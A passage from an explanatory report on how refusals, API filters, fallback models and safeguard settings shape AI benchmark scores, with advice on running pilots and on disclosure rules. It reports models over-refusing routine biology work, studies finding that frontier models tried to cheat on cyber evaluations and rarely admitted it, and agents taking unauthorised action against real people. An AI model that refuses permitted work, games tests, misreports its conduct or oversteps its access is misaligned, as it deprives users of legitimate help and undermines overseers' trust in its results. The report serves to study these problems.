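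The researchers attribute this to Anthropic's access path, meaning everything between the customer and the answer, rather than to the models' weights. They report that 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals have the reason code "safety policy", but this is limited evidence because they assign the code automatically when a reply comes back marked as filtered. Better evidence comes from a follow-up test on 36 of the prompts. The great majority of Anthropic's refusals in that test came back with the mark, which means a filter, rather than the model, stopped those requests. Anthropic's filters also stopped requests in June, which lowered Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond.

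In the same follow-up, the researchers tried four alternative system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The refusal rates of the two Claude models changed by at most 6.7 points, while those of the three other models changed by 27 to 87 points, mainly when the instructions told the model to be strict. A company building a product on one of those three models can therefore make it much stricter by changing the system prompt, but it has less influence over Claude in either direction.

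RefusalBench also helps a laboratory that knows which tasks it needs done. On benign human proteins, Anthropic's models refused 10.1% of requests to predict a structure and 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. Their average of 43.8% would mislead both a structure laboratory and an enzyme laboratory, and neither could use a biology capability score to estimate how many of its requests the models would answer.

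### LatchBio's 60% and where the blocks come from

RefusalBench consists of single questions that models answer in writing. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) gave agents longer jobs with data files. The researchers, from the biology companies LatchBio and American Wetware, wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 "red-team" tasks, which are fictional projects with a hazard that takes expertise to recognise. They ran each task three times in 16 combinations of model and harness.

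Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. In nearly every combination, the agent refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones, which gives a negative J. The design makes this likely, because many routine tasks contain alarming terms, while the researchers kept such terms out of the hazardous tasks. These values therefore can't be compared with those from RefusalBench, where the wording is nearly the same at every level of risk. They do show that a filter gives little protection if it reacts mainly to wording.

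*Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, LatchBio's summary of the study, describes one setting in which researchers asked GPT-5.5 to judge whether someone should refuse a task on biosecurity grounds, without doing the task itself. The model refused 60% of the routine tasks in this setting, and an API filter accounted for two-thirds of those refusals.

| What the researchers asked GPT-5.5 to do | Blocked by the filter | Refused by the model | Total |
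|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out the routine task | 40% | 4% | 44% |
| Judge whether to refuse it | 40% | 20% | 60% |

The 44% is the relevant figure for a biologist who wants an analysis. The filter blocked the same share of tasks in both settings, so the difference comes from the model's own refusals. Of the tasks that got past the filter, GPT-5.5 refused about 7% when asked to do them and a third when asked to judge them. The question about biosecurity probably made it refuse more often. The harness may also have contributed, since the 60% comes from the Pi harness and Wintermute and colleagues don't name the one behind the 44%.

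Knowing whether a filter or the model blocked a task helps a buyer decide what to do about it. When a filter causes nearly all the refusals, as with the 44%, a provider can exempt a vetted laboratory without changing the model. If the model itself refuses, looser filters won't help. A buyer couldn't learn the cause or the remedy from a capability score of zero on the blocked tasks.

About 10% of the study's runs produced no usable result. The researchers counted these as unblocked, so the true refusal rates could be slightly higher. LatchBio sells software to biologists and benefits if AI companies relax their filters, but the study doesn't claim that a model should accept every routine task. Wintermute and colleagues describe the refusal rate on those tasks as a measure of strictness, which each developer may set differently.

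Other biology tests suggest that models don't have to be this indiscriminate. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that overcautious models refused questions close to dangerous knowledge rather than harmless biology in general. LatchBio later found no mistaken refusals by Grok 4.6, whose refusals came from the model itself rather than a separate filter. It also performed about as well in biology as Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. These results may not last, since SecureBio found that model behaviour changed a lot during the three months its study took.

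### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

The biology and cyber studies each cover one field and a few models. On 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, a broader measure with results for 56 models. It combines the firm's versions of four public tests (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench) with the firm's own AA-Safety-Adversarial, which checks whether refusals hold when a user tries to get past them.

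FORTRESS measures both harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests. According to Scale AI's *Fortress*, the test has more than 1,010 prompts about weapons, terrorism and crime, each paired with a harmless prompt. Scale AI ranks models by how much harmful content they produce and reports the over-refusal score separately. OR-Bench consists of harmless requests that models tend to refuse.

The Safety Index is a weighted average of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the answer rate on harmless ones, with more weight on the refusals. Artificial Analysis includes the harmless requests because a model that refused everything would otherwise come first. It gives refusals more weight because the harms are severe.

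Which model ranks first can depend on the weight given to refusals. An average with equal weights ranks models in the same order as J. The next table compares that average with one that counts refusals double, a weight chosen only for illustration.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 95% | 80% |
| Harmless requests answered | 70% | 95% |
| Average with equal weights | 82.5 | 87.5 |
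| Average if refusals count double | 86.7 | 85.0 |

Model B scores higher than Model A with equal weights, but lower if correct refusals of harmful requests count double, although A refuses six times as many harmless requests. With the double weight, a model that refused everything would score 67 and one that answered everything would score 33. This weighting may be right for a public chatbot. A hospital or security firm with trained staff might give more weight to answering harmless requests, which it can do by looking up both rates instead of the combined score.

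Artificial Analysis limits the index to harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right answer depends more on judgement or context. This makes the labels more reliable than those in RefusalBench's dual-use tier, but it also excludes much of the grey area in which models refuse professionals. A model could score well by refusing to help with obvious crimes and still turn down an authorised penetration tester.

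The firm developed the underlying list of risks with NVIDIA and Microsoft, with support from other companies, including AI21 and Reflection. Several of these companies make their own models and have an interest in which risks the list includes.

#### Open-weight models without their filters

Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, with whatever filters those services apply. It runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own machines without safety classifiers. It does this because the index simulates a motivated attacker, who can run a downloaded model without the classifiers but can't remove them from a company's servers.

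This is a fair way to compare how easily someone could misuse each model, but a proprietary model's score reflects the model and its filters together, while an open model's score reflects the model alone. Much of a gap between the two could come from the filters. A vendor table can contain the reverse mismatch, as when OpenAI compared Astra, without its production safeguards, to rivals whose safeguards it didn't always specify.

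A company that adds its own classifier to an open model will have a different product from the one in the index. The classifier should raise the refusal rate on harmful requests and will probably raise it on harmless ones too, so the combined score could rise or fall. The company would have to test its own set-up to find out which.

The result for the bare model is still useful to that company, because the model's own refusals are all that remain if the classifier fails or someone switches it off. The model's capability score would be the same whether or not it had any refusals. Zico Kolter, who co-founded the AI safety company Gray Swan and co-wrote the study of agents on real websites, told reporters that anyone hosting an open model wants to know that it has reasonable alignment built in, iAfrica reports.

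## How to read a lab's evaluation claims

A published score helps a reader only if the test conditions resemble the reader's own. For example, someone who hosts an open model needs results without a provider's filters, while an ordinary customer of OpenAI or Anthropic needs results that include them. The table compares the test conditions for eight results from 2026.

| Result | Model version | Safeguards | Treatment of refusals | Question it answers |
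|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vals AI, GPQA Diamond, strict | Claude Fable 5, June | Production | Failures | How many answers does Fable itself get right on an ordinary account? |
| Vals AI, GPQA Diamond, blended | Claude Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 | Production | The substitute's answers count | How many correct answers does a customer with fallback get? |
| ExploitBench | Claude Mythos Preview and eight public models | Not recorded in full | No fixed rule; runs with a substitute left out | How far did each model get under the access it had? |
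| ExploitGym | GPT-5.5 | Filters off, then on | Failures | What can a vetted researcher get, and what can an ordinary customer get? |
| OpenAI's ExploitBench score | GPT-6 Astra | Production safeguards off | Not given | What can Astra do with known flaws in five attempts? |
| CyberBench | Claude Opus 5.5 | Production, then verified access | Failures; substitutes count by default | How much bug-finding and repair gets done at each level of access? |
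| BB Arena | 31 configurations | Not given for each model | More than 10 in 100 removes a configuration from the ranking | Which of the models that mostly comply solve the most targets? |
| CatastropheBench | GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 | Not given | Listed beside the score | Did any attempt produce a working exploit? |

ExploitGym and CyberBench are the most informative about restrictions because each tested one model on the same tasks at two levels of access. The two GPQA rows show what a substitute adds. In the other rows, the effect of the safeguards can't be separated from differences between models, accounts or harnesses.

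### Checking a published number

A benchmark score may not come from the model a reader can buy. OpenAI, for example, listed Mythos's results under Fable. A reader should look for the exact version, reasoning effort and access tier, and for open-weight models, the hosting company. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to record the host because some hosts may compress a model or limit how much text it can handle.

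The label "safeguards off" needs the same care, since OpenAI's descriptions of its Astra tests did not make clear which safeguards it had removed. The network wants testers who use jailbreaks to record the methods and their effects. A score reached with jailbreaks estimates what a determined attacker could get from the model and is a poor guide to normal use.

When a model refuses some tasks, a reader needs four counts to work out the strict, blended and answered-only scores: the total number of tasks, how many the named model refused, how many it solved, and how many of the refused tasks a substitute solved.

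The number of attempts can affect a score as much as the model does. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each task on any attempt, and the tester allows five attempts. The model scores 20% if the tester averages the attempts, 67% if one success is enough, and 6% if at least three attempts must succeed. All three rules are in use in some form, so a percentage is hard to interpret without its rule. The harness, time limit and tools are also worth checking.

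A lab should give the same details for rivals' scores as for its own model's. It may have tested the rival model itself, copied a figure from the rival's announcement, or taken one from a leaderboard. The network says evaluators should always mark every model's output by the same criteria, but may use different prompts and settings to see each model's best performance. The comparison is fair only if they put similar effort into each model, but a lab knows its own model best.

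Readers can use the date to identify which safeguards and which edition of the benchmark applied. It also helps them judge whether the benchmark still separates good models from better ones. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, cites a warning in Stanford's AI Index that tests meant to last for years now become too easy within months. David Slater, co-founder of the security firm Armadin, said that his company's agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. He has an interest in saying so, but ExploitBench also became too easy between May and September.

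The last check is who ran the test, who supplied access and who paid. Some testers in the table sell products to AI labs or depend on them for access, so it helps if they publish transcripts that outsiders can check. It also helps if they preregister their methods, which means writing them down before testing the model. If those methods include how to count refusals, testers can't later choose the rule that gives the more flattering result.

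### When the gap has another cause

A large gap between two scores may have nothing to do with refusals. On 3 September, the day OpenAI released Astra, ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive reasoning puzzles. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a score of 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context during a long task.

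That gap of 37.2 points is almost the same size as the one between Fable 5's blended and strict scores on GPQA Diamond. But refusals are very unlikely to explain the 37.2-point gap, since the puzzles have nothing to do with hacking or biology. ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models' scores. A developer whose product uses OpenAI's features might reasonably care more about the 99.9%, but can't compare it with a rival's score from the Standard harness.

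Unlike refusals, which lower a score, cheating can raise it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defines cheating as reaching a task's goal by a shortcut that was unintended or against the task's rules. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, all five models tested on cyber tasks sometimes tried to cheat, for instance by looking up answers or interfering with the test software. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Each model made 475 runs, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*.

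These are rates of attempts, and AISI treats them as lower limits because its AI monitor may have missed some attempts. They don't mean that AISI's scores are inflated by the same amount. Its staff read transcripts before publishing a capability result, and as far as they know, no model has cheated successfully in the results they report. Asking the models can't replace reading the transcripts, because when questioned, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

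*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) estimates how a score can change when nobody does this reading. Kouremetis works for Dreadnode, which sells a platform for running AI agents on security tasks, and used that platform for the study. The study tested 22 models on 23 public hacking challenges from Cybench. The Frontier Model Forum lists Amazon, Anthropic and Meta among the companies that have cited Cybench in their own documents.

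With an ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the challenges on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, so only 26.1% of attempts were clean passes. That 15-point gap could easily change a ranking, and for some models the pass rate was up to five times the clean rate.

The figure depends on a strict definition of cheating, though. The ordinary prompt didn't forbid web searches and the harness supplied a search tool, so some of the "cheating" was tool use that was not prohibited. Those searches still make the score unreliable as a measure of skill, because a model that finds a published solution hasn't shown that it could work one out. Kouremetis also used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the main judge, although it was one of the 22 models tested. A separate program checked its verdicts, and a person settled the remaining disagreements. Earlier audits of Cybench found far less cheating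 (0.3% of logs in NIST's audit and 3.4% of successful runs in another study), but they covered other models and set-ups.

Telling the models not to cheat reduced the share of runs with a cheating attempt from 33.0% to 8.5%. Even under the sternest warning, eight models passed some challenges by cheating. An instruction against cheating is therefore a sensible step, but when a lab reports using one, readers should still ask whether anyone checked the transcripts.

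Refusals and cheating can also hide each other's effect on a score. If a model passes 45 of a benchmark's 100 tasks, ten of them by cheating, and refuses another 20, its published score is 45%. It solved only 35 tasks honestly, but it might have been able to solve the ten it cheated on and the 20 it refused, so its ability could be anywhere from 35% to 65%. A rival that scores 45% without refusing or cheating could therefore be up to 10 points better or 20 points worse.

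### Which score suits which reader

An ordinary API customer should look for a strict score measured under production safeguards by a tester with the same kind of account. If the customer plans to turn on fallback, the blended score is a better predictor, but only if the test used the same fallback model. A customer who does only one kind of work should use the results for that work rather than an overall average.

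A security team with verified access needs a score measured at its own access tier. The ordinary score will probably be too low, and a score with all safeguards off will probably be too high. Scores can also differ greatly between verified tiers, as Anthropic's trials of Opus 5.5 showed. A team that hasn't yet been accepted should plan on the ordinary score, because it may have only ordinary access for some time.

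The best evidence of a model's capability comes from runs with safeguards off, a documented harness and transcripts that somebody has read. If only a safeguarded run exists, a researcher can report the full range of scores the model might have achieved without refusals, and should narrow that range only with further evidence, such as another model's results on the same tasks.

Officials who assess risk need to know the most a model can do, and they may prefer worst-case figures to averages. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with some safety filters disabled and access to the open internet. Such tests can be dangerous, and in July 2026 AISI discovered that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

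An official needs to know both the model's capability ceiling and how well its safeguards hold when someone tries to get past them, because the public will mostly use the model with its safeguards on. If the model refuses some tasks in the capability test, the cautious course is to count them as solved, as OpenAI did with Astra's biology questions. For a customer, it makes more sense to count them as unsolved. The Frontier Model Forum also advises against basing a decision on a single test, since one result rarely shows clearly that a model has crossed a risk threshold.

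### A pilot on the buyer's own tasks

None of these scores comes from the buyer's own work. A company about to spend a lot of money can run a pilot on that work, and the pilot need not be large or complicated.

The tasks should be drawn at random from recent work, so that dull ones are included. The company should use the account, access tier, software and settings it intends to use later. It should write and adjust its prompts on a handful of separate tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes tuning and scoring on the same items as one of the most common and consequential mistakes, because fitting the prompts to those items makes the score too high.

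For every task, the log should contain:

- the date, the account and the exact request
- the model requested and the model that replied
- the reason given for the end of the reply, with any policy label
- any text or finished work that arrived before a block
- the time, the cost and the number of retries
- a person's verdict on the result

It's easy to overlook which model replied, since some tools record a switch to another model only in a separate log. Someone should also read a sample of the replies, since a partial answer that leaves out the useful step won't be labeled as a refusal.

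Suppose a company tests a model on 60 tasks. The model solves 33, fails at 15 and refuses 12, and the substitute solves five of those 12. The strict score is 55%, the blended score 63% and the refusal rate 20%. The company's next step depends on the 12 refusals. If a classifier caused them and they all involve malware, verified access might fix the problem. If the model itself declined, rewording the requests might help more than changing tiers. And if the substitute did well on those tasks at half the price, the company might send similar tasks straight to it.

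The company should run the same 60 tasks on at least one alternative, perhaps an open-weight model on its own machines. Resending some refused requests on another day can also help show whether the refusals are consistent. A company with confidential code should check how long the provider keeps the data before starting.

### What 60 tasks can show

Small pilots leave more doubt than people tend to expect. If a model refuses none of 60 tasks, its true refusal rate could still be about 5%, at 95% confidence, because a model with a 5% rate has a 0.95⁶⁰ chance, or about 4.6%, of refusing none of them. Dividing three by the number of tasks gives a quick approximation of this upper limit. To lower the limit to 1%, the company would need about 300 tasks with no refusals.

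If the model refuses three of the 60, the observed rate is 5%, but anything from about 1% to 14% is plausible.

This calculation assumes that the tasks represent the company's work and are independent. Filters respond to content, so ten requests about one project may all pass or all fail. If the 60 tasks consist of ten from each of six projects, and the filter treats every request within a project alike, the company has only six independent observations. No refusals in six would allow a true rate as high as 39%, so 60 tasks from 60 different projects would provide much stronger evidence.

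A random sample can also contain too little of the work that matters most. If a team spends 90% of its time reading logs and 10% analysing malware, a random sample of 60 tasks would include about six on malware. The team could instead test 30 tasks of each type and weight the results by time spent. If the model refuses none of the log tasks and 12 of the 30 malware tasks, its estimated overall refusal rate is 0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 40%, or 4%. The 40% rate is probably more useful to the person who analyses the malware.

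Success rates are uncertain too. The standard error of a score *p* on *n* independent tasks is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a score of 50% on 60 tasks, that is about 6.5 percentage points, so the 95% range runs from roughly 37% to 63%. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks, or 240.

When two models attempt the same 60 tasks and score 50% and 60%, the ten-point difference has a margin of error of about 18 points if we treat the runs as separate samples. Comparing the results task by task, as with the CyberBench pairs, can be more conclusive. If the better model solved every task the other solved plus six more, chance alone would make all six differences favor the same model about once in 32 comparisons.

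Running each of 60 tasks three times gives 180 results, but the repeats show only how consistent the model is, not how it would do on work outside the sample. NIST AI 800-3 uses statistical models to estimate how hard each item is and separate the sources of variation in scores. NIST's researchers tested this on 22 AI models and three benchmarks and found that it measured uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods. For a pilot of 60 tasks, reporting the number of tasks and a realistic margin of error is usually enough.

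### What official guidance asks testers to disclose

Buyers would have less to reconstruct if labs reported their safeguards and refusals in a standard way. The official guidance partly provides such a standard.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary benchmark practices for labs, and took comments until 31 March 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) drew on its authors' research into the reliability of AI agents.

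The international network's guidance, *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), builds on that draft. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published it on 24 July. It covers safeguards in more depth than refusals, and recommends that evaluators record the state of the safeguards, the model version, the provider, the number of attempts, how they were combined and the uncertainty of the result.

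But the guidance contains no rule for scoring a refused task or a substitute's answer, so an evaluator could follow every recommendation and publish either a strict or a blended score. It excludes tests of refusals, the interpretation of results, and tests of agents. Most of the cyber benchmarks in the table above are tests of agents, though the guidance notes that many of its practices apply to such tests. Finally, it is written for third-party evaluators, not for labs that fill in their own vendor tables.

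According to the network, the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity. External validity means that results under test conditions carry over to real conditions. A score measured with safeguards off could be externally valid for an attacker who has bypassed them but not for a customer.

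AISI and the Frontier Model Forum describe practice but do not set rules for vendor tables. Developers often test models both before and after adding safeguards, so labs would help readers by publishing both sets of results side by side.

The US testing standards that were due in August have done little for public disclosure so far. President Trump ordered them on 2 June in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber capabilities and to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". It also called for a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them.

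The order doesn't mention whether the agencies should test with safeguards on or how they should count refusals. It tells them to share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" but doesn't require them to tell the public. The framework might cover these points, but the White House hasn't published it. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reports that officials announced on 3 August that the framework was complete, without releasing the document, the metrics or a start date. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that it was still unpublished on 10 September. It was also unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that outsiders didn't know which models it covers.

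*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes how the non-profit Protect Democracy sued for information about the administration's AI testing framework. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

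Six AI companies signed a separate White House accord on 29 September. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists safety policies, risk reviews, audits and third-party evaluations among the voluntary commitments. Third-party evaluations could produce better numbers, depending on what the evaluators are allowed to publish.

### Reasons for withholding details

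A lab has a good security reason to withhold some details. Attackers could use a list of the prompts its classifiers blocked and allowed to find wording that works, and they could also learn from transcripts of successful exploits. Benchmark owners have a reason to keep their questions out of training data. A lab that gives the government early access may also have to accept confidentiality terms, which the executive order explicitly provides for.

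These reasons don't apply to the basic facts about a score. An attacker learns almost nothing from "classifiers off, five attempts" or "12 of 60 refused". OpenAI and Anthropic evidently considered such totals safe to release, since OpenAI has published completion rates for Astra with default and with Daybreak Blue access, and Anthropic has published the number of trials its classifiers blocked at each access tier.

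Labs' commercial reasons for not disclosing results under production safeguards are harder to address. Such a run costs money and may score near zero on a test where a rival reports 40%. If only one lab discloses its result, it could look worse than labs that don't. This is a reason to require every vendor table to give the access tier and the four counts for each cyber and biology test.

De Mooy (2026) responds similarly to government secrecy in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. She accepts that officials may review powerful models before release and may keep their test methods classified. But she points out that US export rules have long published the thresholds that trigger controls, such as the length of an encryption key, while the methods of assessment stayed secret. Officials could do the same for AI by naming the capabilities that lead to a review. The Federation of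 American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more generally that people should not have to trust institutions about AI's high-stakes outputs when they could have evidence to check.

However, a published threshold is harder to apply if a model's score depends on its safeguards. A model that scores 13% with its filters off and zero with them on could fall on either side of the same threshold. The government would have to state whether it tests with filters on or off, which it could do without revealing any test questions.
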